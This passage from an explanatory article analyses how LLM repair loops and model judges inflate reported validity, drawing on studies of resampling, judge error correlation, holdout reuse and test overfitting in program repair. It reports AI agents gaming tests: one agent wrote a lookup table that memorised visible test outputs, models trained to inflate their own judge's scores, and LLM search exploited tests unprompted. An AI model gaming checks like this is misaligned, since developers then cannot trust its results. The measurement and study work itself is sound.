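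These repairs used a single attempt at each task. When the team used attempts from three models, the loop repaired 20 rubrics that it had accepted based on one attempt. Reviewer agents audited 19 of these repairs and judged 11 to be improvements and 4 to be regressions. The acceptance rule was the same, so "accepted" partly meant that no attempt had yet exposed a defect. The researchers do not count these repairs as a proven gain, because they graded the rubrics on the same spreadsheets that had guided the repairs.

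### Separate tests for starting and accepting a repair

A pipeline can also use one test to decide whether to repair an output and another to decide whether to keep the repaired version. *Guarded Repair for Harm-Aware Post-hoc Replacement of LLM Mathematical Reasoning* (Xia, 2026) does this on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems. A model had already answered 95.60% of them correctly, which left 58 errors to fix and 1,261 correct answers to protect.

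The trigger is deliberately sensitive. It checks for arithmetic errors, missing quantities and surface signs that the model has misread the problem, such as attaching a number to the wrong object. It flagged 508 answers, including 43 of the 58 wrong ones, so the other 465 were false alarms. If Xia had used the trigger as the final test, only 61.5% of the original answers would have passed, which is far below their true accuracy.

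For each flagged answer, a stronger model writes up to three replacements. The system keeps the original unless a replacement meets a separate set of conditions:

- it changes the final answer;
- it contains a calculation that supports the new answer;
- it shows no high-risk sign of a misreading;
- it scores at least 0.60 on the misreading check, where 1 means no warning signs.

The listed trigger threshold on the misreading check is 0.80, so a replacement can pass with a score that would make an original answer suspect. The other conditions compensate for the lower acceptance threshold. The system fixed 17 errors and broke no correct answers when a supporting calculation was required, compared with 15 fixed and two broken without that requirement.

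Xia used the correct answers only for evaluation, so they served as a withheld final test. The 20 replacements that the system accepted had all necessarily passed its acceptance conditions, but the correct answers showed that only 17 (85%) were right. They also showed that in eight cases the system rejected a correct replacement and kept a wrong original. The system's own acceptance figures would not have shown either problem.

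Final accuracy rose to 96.89%. In three further runs on the same original answers, the system fixed 12 to 19 errors and broke zero to two correct answers per run, so the clean result of the main run was partly luck. Separating the two tests reduced the harm from unnecessary repair, but the remaining harm was visible only by comparison with the answer key.

### When one test is enough

One test is enough if passing it is the whole requirement. Suppose a developer uses a model to repair damaged JSON files and promises only that a program will be able to parse them. Any file that parses is then valid by definition, so the false acceptance rate is zero. A simple way to check whether parsing is the whole requirement is to ask whether an empty record, `{}`, would be acceptable, and for the wholesaler it would not be.

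A test that runs the output can also be enough if it checks the actual goal. In the TextWorld experiment by Ray and Goyal, a plan succeeded only if it won the game, so there was no other kind of validity to check. This works only if the developer has encoded the goal correctly. Jiang and colleagues found a household task in which the instruction was to put a heated apple on the dining table, but the hidden success test required it on the counter, so a simulated robot that followed the instruction could never pass. The team corrected the goal to match the instruction and required the task to go through all its checks again.

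The stopping test is also enough when the developer only wants to know how the loop is performing. The wholesaler can watch for a sudden fall in the acceptance rate, which might mean that a customer has changed its email layout.

Even when the output only needs to be readable, the developer should check the delivered file with the same parser that the receiving program uses, because one program can accept a file that another rejects, as happened with Digibee's validator and engine.

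## How reusing one test inflates the validity rate

If the test that ends the repair loop accepts some invalid outputs, a developer who reports its pass rate as the validity rate counts those outputs as successes. The *inflation* is the reported validity rate minus the share of requests that end with a valid output. It depends on how often the test accepts invalid outputs, how much the requests vary in difficulty, and whether error messages lead the repairer to produce invalid outputs that pass.

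### Independent attempts of equal difficulty

The simplest model treats each repair as a new attempt, independent of the last one. Let *q* be the probability that an attempt is valid. (In the earlier formula for a batch's pass mark, *q* was the invalid share.) In the fix-and-damage model, this means α = q and β = 1 − q.

The validator accepts an attempt if it is valid and escapes false rejection, or if it is invalid and gets through anyway. The probability of acceptance per attempt is therefore

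a = q(1 − ρ1) + (1 − q)ρ0.

A request fails only if the validator rejects the first generation and all K repairs, so the probability of acceptance within K repairs is

1 − (1 − a)^(K+1).

The valid share of accepted outputs is

q(1 − ρ1) / a.

This last formula does not contain K, so more rounds raise the number of accepted outputs but do not change the probability that an accepted output is wrong.

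With q = 0.6, ρ0 = 0.2 and ρ1 = 0.05, the validator accepts 0.57 + 0.08 = 65% of attempts, and 0.57 / 0.65 = 87.7% of accepted outputs are valid. The table shows what happens as the budget grows:

| Repairs allowed | Requests accepted | Requests with a valid output | Inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.0% | 57.0% | 8.0 |
| 1 | 87.8% | 77.0% | 10.8 |
| 2 | 95.7% | 83.9% | 11.8 |
| 3 | 98.5% | 86.4% | 12.1 |

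The developer would report 98.5%, but only 86.4% of customers would get a correct record. Repair raises acceptance by 33.5 points and valid outputs by 29.4, so most of the improvement is real. Two-thirds of the final 12.1-point inflation existed before any repair. Under these assumptions, the inflation cannot exceed 12.3 points, and if ρ0 were zero there would be none, whatever the repair budget.

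Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the same formula for a system that draws a fixed number of candidates and picks one at random from those the verifier accepts. The result also covers a loop that stops at the first acceptance, because a random pick is equivalent to taking the first accepted candidate in a random order. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) shows that, in the limit of unlimited attempts, the accuracy of the accepted answer converges to the verifier's precision, the share of accepted answers that are valid.

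LLM judges can have a ρ0 well above 0.2. In the experiments of *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, they accepted between 36% and 88% of invalid outputs. If ρ0 were 0.5 in the example above, the loop would accept 99.7% of requests, but only 73.8% would end with a valid output.

### Easy and hard orders

Real requests differ in difficulty, which makes the inflation grow much faster. Suppose the wholesaler receives a batch of 1,000 orders that is more difficult overall than its trial run. Half the orders are easy, and each attempt at an easy order is valid with probability 0.9. The other half are hard, perhaps because the customer refers to earlier orders, and each attempt is valid with probability 0.1. The validator has ρ0 = 0.2 and ρ1 = 0.

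In round 0, the validator accepts 92% of the easy records and 28% of the hard ones, which makes 460 + 140 = 600. Of these, 450 + 50 = 500 are valid. The 400 rejected records consist of 40 easy and 360 hard ones, so the repairer works almost entirely on hard orders. The expected results, rounded to whole records, are:

| Round | Attempts | Newly accepted | Of these, valid | Valid share of newly accepted | Reported rate so far | Valid share of all accepted so far |
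|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 600 | 500 | 83% | 60.0% | 83% |
| 1 | 400 | 138 | 72 | 52% | 73.8% | 78% |
| 2 | 262 | 76 | 29 | 38% | 81.3% | 74% |
| 3 | 187 | 52 | 19 | 36% | 86.6% | 72% |

After three repairs, reported validity has risen from 60% to 86.6%, while the valid share of accepted outputs has fallen from 83% to 72%. At that point 62% of requests have a valid record, so reported validity overstates the true rate by almost 25 points, up from 10 before any repairs. The validator accepts one invalid record in five in round 3, just as in round 0, but the records it checks in round 3 include far more invalid ones for each valid one.

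A developer who applied the formulas for equal difficulty, with the average q = 0.5 for every order, would predict 974 accepted records and 812 valid ones instead of the correct 866 and 620. Iyengar gives a real case of the same mistake. Llama 3 8B solved problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, 27% of the time on average. If all problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. Calculating from each problem's measured solve rate gives only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

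The fault lies in presenting 86.6% as the share of correct records, not in using repair. Repair still produces 120 more valid records than the first generation alone, but the extra rounds also let through about 146 more wrong records. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong record does.

### Resampling with imperfect verifiers

The best-known study of this effect concerns resampling, in which a program generates new solutions until one passes. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (first released as "Inference Scaling fLaws"), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used HumanEval's original unit tests to accept solutions, then judged those solutions with HumanEval+, which adds many hidden tests to the same problems. They point out that using the original tests for both steps would have hidden the errors in the accepted solutions.

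The share of accepted solutions that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, even though each fresh attempt had no memory of earlier failures. This happened because most problems were either easy or hard for a given model, so the ones left after a few attempts were mostly hard.

Stroebl and colleagues also built a model much like the order example. For Llama 3.1 8B, they set the probability of a correct solution at 0.87 on easy tasks and 0.13 on hard ones, with a ρ0 of 0.25 and a ρ1 of zero. They classed 58% of tasks as easy. With these values, one rejection lowers the probability that a task is easy from 58% to 17%, and a second lowers it to 3%. A rejection is therefore strong evidence that the task is hard, so the next acceptance deserves less trust.

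To find the best number of attempts, they gave each accepted correct solution a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each accepted wrong one. When the penalty was 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models tested, even if computing was free. The same calculation works for the wholesaler. With a penalty of 1 per wrong record, round 1 gains 72 and loses about 66, which makes it barely worthwhile, while round 2 gains 29 and loses 47. With a penalty of 4, even round 1 produces a net loss.

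The study covers short Python problems and models from 2024 or earlier. Wrong acceptances rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but gradually for Code Llama, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. The generalisation gap came largely from the problems with the weakest tests.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found a similar rise in mathematics. They generated up to eight solutions per problem with Qwen3-8B and accepted those whose final answer matched the reference. Three mathematicians with PhDs then checked a random sample of accepted solutions, and two LLM judges reassessed correctness as well. The table gives the percentage of accepted solutions that each evaluator found wrong, grouped by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected solution:

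| Evaluator | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 28.0 | 35.0 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 11.8 | 18.4 | 24.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6.7 | 9.5 | 12.6 |

Every accepted solution had the right final answer, so most of these errors were probably in the reasoning and may matter less to someone who only needs the answer. The judges found the same upward trend, but the stricter judge flagged about half as many solutions as the mathematicians did, and the other flagged about a quarter as many. A developer who used one of these judges to audit late acceptances could tell that they were worse, but not by how much.

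A better generator also changes ρ0. On HumanEval, Iyengar found that the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong solutions from Vicuna 7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is consistent with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weaker models' accepted solutions are wrong more often, because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes, even though the ones it makes are harder to detect. If the wholesaler changes its model, it has to measure ρ0 again.

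Resampling theory describes a repair loop well if each round is effectively a fresh attempt, but less well if the repairer can use the rejected record and the error message. A good message can raise *q* for a hard order, as the list of admissible commands did in the TextWorld experiment, which raises the valid share of accepted records above the ceiling set by resampling. The message can also change ρ0. But the repairer may copy the same wrong product into every version, in which case three repairs add much less than three new attempts would.

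### When feedback raises the false acceptance rate

An error message reveals what the validator checks, so the repairer can produce a value that passes but is still wrong, like the date in the Leeds order. A wrong record may therefore be more likely to pass after a repair than when first generated.

Suppose this raises ρ0 from 0.2 in round 0 to 0.5 in every later round, and that everything else in the example with easy and hard orders stays the same:

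| After three repairs | ρ0 stays at 0.2 | ρ0 rises to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Records accepted | 866 | 967 |
| Valid records among them | 620 | 597 |
| Valid share of accepted records | 72% | 62% |
| Inflation (points) | 24.6 | 37.0 |

The reported rate rises by ten points while the number of valid records falls by 22. Valid records are lost because a false acceptance ends the loop, so a hard order that might have been repaired correctly in round 2 or 3 never reaches that round. The figure of 0.5 is invented, but the example shows that the pass rate can rise while valid records are lost, even if no repair damages a valid record.

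Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured a large rise in ρ0 when a model trained against its own judgments. Qwen3-4B answered GSM8K problems, judged its answers, and then trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. Zhou kept the correct answers out of both the prompts and the training, so they served as a withheld test. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 65% to 91%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, accuracy rose by three points and the judge's inflation barely changed, which suggests that training against the judge caused the problem.

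This result shows what strong pressure from a judge can do, but it does not predict the effect of three repairs. Training changes the model's weights over many examples, whereas a repair loop usually changes only the prompt. Zhou reports the same pattern without training, when a system picks the best of several samples in code and competition mathematics. The experiments in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) are closer to a repair loop. One model wrote essays and revised them using feedback and scores from a second copy of itself, while people scored the essays by the same criteria. Zhou cites the paper as a case of inflated judge scores.

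Accuracy also limits how far a judge can exaggerate. When the validator checks every current output, the pass rate exceeds true validity by

(1 − Q)ρ0 − Qρ1,

where Q is the truly valid share. This can't be more than 1 − Q. Zhou had suppressed the model's reasoning to keep accuracy low, which left plenty of room for inflation. In a test where the model could reason and started at 84% accuracy, the gap was only 8.6 points. If 95% of the wholesaler's delivered records are valid, no validator can overstate that figure by more than five points, but the wholesaler needs some other evidence to know that the figure is 95%.

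### Random errors and shared blind spots

Calling the judge again on the finished records reduces the inflation only to the extent that the judge's errors vary randomly between calls. It does not help with a *blind spot*, a kind of error the judge misses on every or nearly every call. The wrong lamp in the York order might be an example.

Take the 866 accepted records from the example with a constant ρ0. Of these, 246 are invalid and 62% of the original requests have a valid record. Suppose the validator is a model judge and the wholesaler makes one fresh call per record:

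| Source of the false acceptances | Invalid records accepted again | New pass rate over 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| All random | 49 | 66.9% |
| Half random, half blind spots | 137 | 75.6% |
| All blind spots | 246 | 86.6% |

In the middle row, 10% of all invalid records pass every time and the other 90% pass about 11% of the time, which gives a ρ0 of 0.2. The fresh call removes most of the random false acceptances, but all 123 records in the blind spot remain. More calls would remove the remaining random errors but not those 123. The wholesaler can't tell from the judge's average error rate which row applies, because ρ0 is 0.2 in all three.

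Iyengar uses a similar model, in which each candidate has its own probability of acceptance. A majority vote over many calls accepts candidates whose probability is above one half and rejects those below it. Voting therefore helps reject wrong answers that the judges accept only occasionally, but makes those they accept most of the time more likely to pass.

In data from eight LLM judges, repeated judging helped on one benchmark but not on another. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, at least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the 11,015 wrong answers. Replacing one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine such calls raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and the final success rate hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. The success rate rose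 by 1.2 points with four candidates per question and by 4.8 points with 64. Developers therefore have to test repeated judging on labelled examples from their own task.

Using different models helps less than their number suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within juries built from a single Qwen3 model and 0.66 to 0.71 within MiniMax juries. Mixing model families under the same prompt did not make the errors independent.

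The generator and the judge can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. Some judges also significantly overstated the accuracy of models from their own provider. If the wholesaler uses one model to write, repair and judge records, a misreading of "the same lamps as last time" may pass all three stages.

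Zhou's results suggest that part of the problem is showing the judge a finished answer. A judge prompted to solve the problem again still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the candidate, it accepted 1.2%, and could do so only by producing the same wrong answer itself. For an order, the judge would first extract the product from the email and then compare it with the record. This reduces the dependence between the judge and the generator, but both may still misread the email in the same way.

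### The reusable holdout

Reusing test data causes a related problem in statistics. A *holdout set* is data kept out of model building so that it can be used to estimate the model's accuracy fairly. The estimate is no longer fair if earlier results on the holdout influence the model. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) lists several ways this happens, including using a holdout to check a stopping condition.

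One experiment demonstrated the effect with data that contained nothing to learn. Each of 20,000 cases had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new data. The researchers split the cases into a training half and a holdout half. They kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves and was large enough in each, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. It was right over 63% of the time on the holdout, because they had also used the holdout to choose the attributes and the classifier therefore fit some of its chance patterns.

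Their remedy, Thresholdout, limits what the analyst learns from the holdout:

1. For each question, it compares the result on the training data with the result on the holdout.
2. If the two are close, it returns only the training result.
3. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the holdout result with random noise added and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

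In the random-label experiment, this prevented the false 63%. The guarantee requires that the holdout cases be independent draws from one population.

In both holdout reuse and a repair loop, a test result determines what happens next, and the developer then reports that result as if it were independent evidence. But the errors have different sources. Reusing a holdout gives misleading results because the holdout is a finite sample, even when every label is correct, and a larger sample reduces the error. The York record passes because the validator never checks the product against the email, so processing a million orders instead of a thousand would give a more precise estimate of the same inflated rate.

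Thresholdout is also poorly suited to the messages inside the loop. It protects the holdout by revealing as little as possible, but repair requires messages that identify the wrong field. Adding noise to those messages would make repair worse, and the validator still would not compare lamp codes.

The analogy works much better for a developer who tunes the whole pipeline. Suppose the wholesaler tries 20 prompts on the same 200 labelled emails and reports the best result. If each prompt is truly 80% accurate and their errors are independent, the best one will score about 85% by luck alone. With 2,000 emails, the expected overestimate falls from about five points to under two. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) describes a safeguard for agents that repeatedly revise themselves against one benchmark. The agent learns only whether each change passed, and the method divides a fixed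 error allowance among all possible sequences of decisions.

In practice, reuse often does less harm than the worst-case theory allows. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 100 Kaggle machine-learning competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting. It also cites replications of image benchmarks in which fresh data changed the scores but largely preserved the models' relative progress. One explanation is that developers respond mainly to clear improvements and so extract little information from the test. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI research agents, arguing that a solution that fits into a short description can't carry much detail about the validation set.

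This reassurance comes largely from tests that return a single score. Allouah and Duchi attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random combinations of two models and using the feedback to build a final one. They measured the gap between scores on the reused test and on held-out data, taking the 90th percentile across trials for each benchmark. This gap averaged 4.1 points across the benchmarks when the feedback showed only new records in the overall score. It averaged 8.4 points when the feedback showed results by task for every submission that no earlier one had beaten on all tasks. These were deliberate attacks with up to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

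An automated search may come closer to such an attack than a human developer does. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) treats an LLM that searches for better programs as the analyst in the theory of Dwork and colleagues. It found that leading models exploited the test without any encouragement in the prompt. The overfitting then appears in the code itself, as when GenProg disabled POST requests to close a security hole.

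## What withheld tests find in outputs that passed

Researchers in program repair measured this problem before anyone built repair loops around LLMs. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues ran GenProg and a similar tool on 778 faulty versions of six short C programs that students had submitted as homework. Each program had two independent test suites, one written by the course instructor and one mostly generated by software from a reference solution. The median patch passed all the instructor's tests, which had guided the repair, but only 75% of the generated tests, which had been withheld. When a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were at least as likely to break working behaviour as to fix a fault. The students' own fixes also overfitted, passing the tests used during repair but failing others. When the generated tests guided the repair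 instead, the patches did much worse on the withheld instructor's tests.

Later work found overfitting less severe than feared, at least for the person who reviews the patches. Petke, Martinez and colleagues (2024), in *The Patch Overfitting Problem in Automated Program Repair*, ran ten tools on real Java bugs and found a median of only two test-passing patches per bug. A developer can read two patches quickly and pick the right one or find that neither works. The median reflects the effort of reviewing but doesn't measure what share of the patches is wrong. *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (Williams, Avraam and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, repeats the median of two but also cites studies in which most test-passing patches were wrong. It compares six detectors of overfitted patches with random selection, which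 did better in 71% to 96% of cases, depending on the detector.

Campos, Shariffdeen and colleagues (2025) count every test-passing patch as a success in *Exploring Generalizable Automated Program Repair with Large Language Models*. They justify this by citing the milder result and evidence that passing tests correlates with correctness. But when a loop delivers the first patch that passes, nobody reviews it, so users need to know what share of passing patches are wrong.

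### Patches for real software issues

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues at IBM, 2026) measured that share for LLM repair. SWE-bench collects issues (bug reports and feature requests) from open-source Python projects, together with the tests from the developers' own fixes. A new issue usually has no test, so many systems generate one from the issue text and use it as the stopping test. For each of 449 issues, the researchers used one existing system to write a patch and another to write a test, and kept the developers' tests hidden until the end.

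With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 first patches passed the generated test, and 50 of those (21.8%) failed the real tests. The other 220 issues went into a repair loop of up to 15 rounds. In each round, a model acting as critic chose whether to change the patch or the test. The loop stopped once the test failed on the old code and passed on the new code. Only 22 issues reached that point, and 14 of those patches (63.6%) failed the real tests.

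One of the issues was a request for Django, a web framework, to display stored JSON values as JSON instead of as Python text. The generated test checked only one value, `{"foo": "bar"}`. The first patch failed this test and the repaired patch passed. But if a value has no valid JSON form, the repaired code displays the placeholder for an empty field, whereas the developers' test requires the value itself to be displayed.

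Pooling the first and repaired patches gives 64 failures among 251 accepted patches, or 25.5%. The rate rises by less than four points because only 22 of the 251 came from repair:

(229 × 21.8% + 22 × 63.6%) / 251 = 25.5%

Reporting only the pooled rate would hide that almost two in three repaired patches were wrong. With GPT-4o, the pooled rate rose from 33.0% to 35.9%, although 13 of the 22 repaired patches failed.

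Harder issues are more likely to reach the repair loop, so the higher failure rate after repair does not prove that repair caused the errors. Separating the effect of repair from that of difficulty would have required fresh attempts at the same issues without feedback. The sample is also small, with a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 83% for 14 out of 22.

The loop could also change the test, but it did so in only four of Claude's 22 successful repairs. Weakened tests therefore cannot account for most of the 14 failures.

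Ahmed and colleagues then tried hiding the generated test from the repairer. The repairer learned only whether the patch had passed, with or without additional information such as the suspected faulty line:

| What the repairer received | Claude: passed generated test | Of these, failed real tests | GPT-4o: passed generated test | Of these, failed real tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test and additional information | 22 | 14 (64%) | 22 | 13 (59%) |
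| Pass or fail, with additional information | 18 | 13 (72%) | 17 | 12 (71%) |
| Pass or fail only | 14 | 8 (57%) | 16 | 11 (69%) |

Fewer patches passed the generated test when the repairer could not see it, but those that passed were no more reliable. Chance could easily produce the differences between the failure rates. The repairer still received the hidden test's verdict, so the test was not a withheld test.

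Repair also produced a net gain of only five resolved issues out of 449, despite the eight correct patches. In one of the eight cases, the first patch had already passed the real test. In two cases outside the eight, the first patch had resolved the issue and repair broke it. The generated tests had therefore wrongly rejected at least three good patches.

In a final experiment, the loop used the developers' tests as its stopping test, the best the benchmark could provide. Of the patches that passed these tests, 13 of Claude's 223 (5.8%) and 22 of GPT-4o's 194 (11.3%) broke older tests of behaviour that should not have changed. The number of issues that Claude resolved rose only from 229 to 243 of 449, or about three percentage points. This gain is approximate because the counts are slightly inconsistent, since 243 resolved issues should not exceed the 223 patches that passed. But it suggests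 that much of the limit was the models' ability to solve the issues, which a better test does not change.

Both models are much less capable than those of late 2026, and all the projects are in Python. Ahmed and colleagues did not check whether the models had memorised the published fixes. The exact rates are therefore a poor guide to current systems, but the study shows why a developer should count first-attempt outputs and repaired outputs separately.

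### Single features and combinations

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that write whole programs. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The agent receives a written specification, some starter code and a visible test suite, and can use the tests to improve its program over many steps.

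Each visible test checks one feature. The withheld tests combine features that the specification already requires. In the SQL database task, for example, the visible tests separately check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, while a withheld test may use all three in one query. The reference program for each task passes both suites, so a full score is possible.

Zhao and colleagues define the "reward hacking gap" as the visible pass rate minus the withheld pass rate. Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. They tested Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and an open-source agent with several other models. Nearly all of them scored close to 100% on the visible tests, but scores on the withheld tests varied widely. Claude Code's gap was about 43 to 48 points with each of three search strategies. Stronger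 models generally had smaller gaps, but none had a gap of zero.

The largest gaps grew with program size. The worst gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000 lines. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code. Size is only a rough predictor (R² = 0.21), but the trend is plausible because a larger program has many more ways for its features to interact, while the visible test suites for long tasks are no larger on average than those for short ones.

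The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the search, and for Codex and Claude Code it grew in later steps. An earlier version of the study found a similar trend in GPU code. The agent could measure the speed of one isolated piece of code, and the withheld test measured the training speed of a full model that used it. The share of tasks where only the isolated speed had improved rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

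Search can also discard a better program. In one run on the C compiler task, Codex wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the withheld ones. Later it produced a 2,900-line lookup table that recognised the visible test programs and printed their stored results. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the withheld ones. The search strategy kept the table because it had the highest visible score, and a repair loop with a keep-best rule would do the same.

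### Gaming or failure to generalise

The lookup table is clearly a deliberate exploit, but Zhao and colleagues found such exploits to be rare. Far more often, features that worked individually failed when combined. In one SQL database, the grouping code could not find columns that came from a joined table. That program passed every visible test but only 35% of the withheld ones. An agent, like a person, could write such a program in good faith.

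Some gap would appear even without gaming, because a test that needs several features is harder to pass than a test of one. If each feature works in 95% of cases and the failures are independent, a test that needs four features passes in 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of cases, a gap of 14 points. Reward hacking therefore doesn't account for the whole difference.

Zhao and colleagues also added tests of combined features to the visible suite, which helps show whether agents lacked the ability to make features work together or only the incentive. If they lacked only the incentive, the gap should shrink. In the SQL task it fell from 35 points to 9, but the withheld suite there has only 11 tests, so the change amounts to about three tests. In the C compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and in several others it hardly changed. Some agents apparently could not build a program in which the features worked together,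 even when the visible tests checked for this.

Asking the agent to look for gaming did not reliably reduce it either. In the earlier version of the study, the researchers had the agent review its work for signs of gaming whenever its visible score reached a new high. The share of false improvements fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on the graphics-processor tasks but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on ten algorithm-design problems.

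A third cause is a kind of requirement that the original tests did not cover. One example is a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous human supervision. It passed all of the large public suite of valid C programs that its developers tested it against. On SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the withheld ones. It handled nearly all valid programs correctly but accepted many invalid ones, such as programs that define the same variable twice. The 83.3% also overstates how well it did on new tests, because 150 of the 299 withheld tests came from the public suite that had guided its development. If it passed all 150, it passed only about two-thirds of the rest.

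The cause makes no difference to a published validity rate, because the program fails for its user either way, but it does matter for the repair. Protecting the tests may stop an agent from memorising them, but it will not teach the agent to connect a join with a grouping. A small gap can also be misleading. Some C compilers in the study had a gap of zero because they did not work at all and failed both suites. The withheld pass rate is therefore a better measure of quality than the gap.

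### Tools that worked once

An output may also be software that later tasks reuse. Suppose the wholesaler's model writes a script to read one customer's order emails. The script may produce the right record for today's email and a wrong one for tomorrow's.

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, studied agents that write such tools while they work through a series of tasks, for example a decoder for an unusual data format. During the session, a verifier checked the agent's answer to a task but did not check the tool directly. Afterwards, the researchers ran each saved tool on 10 to 22 withheld inputs for the job that it was meant to do. The agents used Claude Haiku 4.5 and created tools in one of three ways:

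| How the agent created tools | Tools saved | Tools with no correct withheld result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote each tool once, with no repair | 119 | 119 |
| Diagnosed faults and rewrote the tool | 19 | 19 |
| Decided first whether a new tool was needed | 84 | 77 |
| Total | 222 | 215 (96.8%) |

The withheld tests were passable. Hand-written reference tools passed all 16 suites, and Haiku itself wrote a record checker that scored 100% in each of three repeated runs. Most of the failed tools gave no clear warning, since they often returned a wrong value instead of crashing.

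The 215 tools did not necessarily pass a check before they failed. Only 31% to 34% of the verified tasks in these sessions succeeded, so many of the tools probably came from tasks that the agent also got wrong. Even when the agent answered correctly, the tool may not have helped. In the main experiment, agents that could not create tools completed 33.7% of their tasks, almost the same as the 35.8% for agents that wrote each tool once.

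The 222 tools are also far from independent, because they come from three runs of the same eight sessions, and outcomes barely changed between runs. A tool could score zero on every input partly because it returned the right content in a format the suite did not expect.

In a cleaner example, from a trial with a Claude Sonnet model, the agent wrote a decoder and tests for it, and the session completed 95% of its tasks. The decoder scored 50% on the agent's tests and zero on 12 withheld inputs. The tasks had only required it to handle data much like the examples it was written from. A correct answer to the first task is therefore little evidence that a tool works in general, and a developer who plans to reuse the tool has to test it on new inputs.

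### Planning files that solve the wrong problem

The same gap appears outside ordinary code. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) is a standard way to describe a problem to planning software. A problem file lists the objects, the starting state, the goal and sometimes a quantity to minimise. In one standard set of problems, a robot carries balls between rooms. If the file puts a ball in the wrong room at the start, the same kind of error as in the York order with the DL-40, the planner can still find a valid plan, but for a different problem.

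In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini write PDDL problem files from plain-language descriptions. Their stopping test was stricter than most. The file had to parse and use only declared objects and known terms, a planner had to find a plan, and a separate program had to confirm that plan. Finally, a model acting as critic compared the file with the description. The generator had up to two repair rounds.

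The withheld test compared the file with a reference file and ignored differences in object names and the order of facts. The table shows the results when the prompt contained no worked example, as percentages of the files in each set:

| Problems | Accepted before repair | Accepted after repair | Matched reference before repair | Matched reference after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetarium benchmark | 33.3 | 50.0 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
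| AutoPlanBench: blocks, balls and floor tiles | 64.9 | 77.2 | 84.2 | 84.2 |
| AutoPlanBench: depots, logistics and satellites | 40.0 | 41.7 | 66.7 | 56.7 |
| Problems with time or numeric quantities | 35.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Acceptance rose in all four sets, while agreement with the reference rose slightly in one, stayed the same in two and fell in the other. A mismatch does not prove that a file is wrong, because two different files can describe the same problem. For Planetarium, Rosa and colleagues also used a looser test of whether two files were equivalent in meaning. The share of files that were correct by that test rose from 18.3% to 26.7%, so repair helped there, but the gain was only about half as large as the rise in acceptance.

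The last row is the hardest to interpret, because half the files passed the stopping test but none matched the reference. The errors included missing starting values and missing instructions about what to minimise, which can change the problem. But the comparison requires every fact to match exactly, so failing it doesn't mean that every file was useless.

The opposite mistake occurred in the depot, logistics and satellite problems, where 18.3% of the final files matched the reference but failed the stopping test. Repair reduced the number of matching files from 40 to 34 out of 60. Some of those six may have become different but equally good descriptions. However, the pattern is what would result if the test wrongly rejected correct files and repair then damaged them.

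The critic is a likely cause. The researchers read 24 files themselves and compared their judgments with its verdicts:

| | Critic accepted | Critic rejected |
|---|---|---|
| File agreed with the description | 9 | 8 |
| File did not agree | 3 | 4 |

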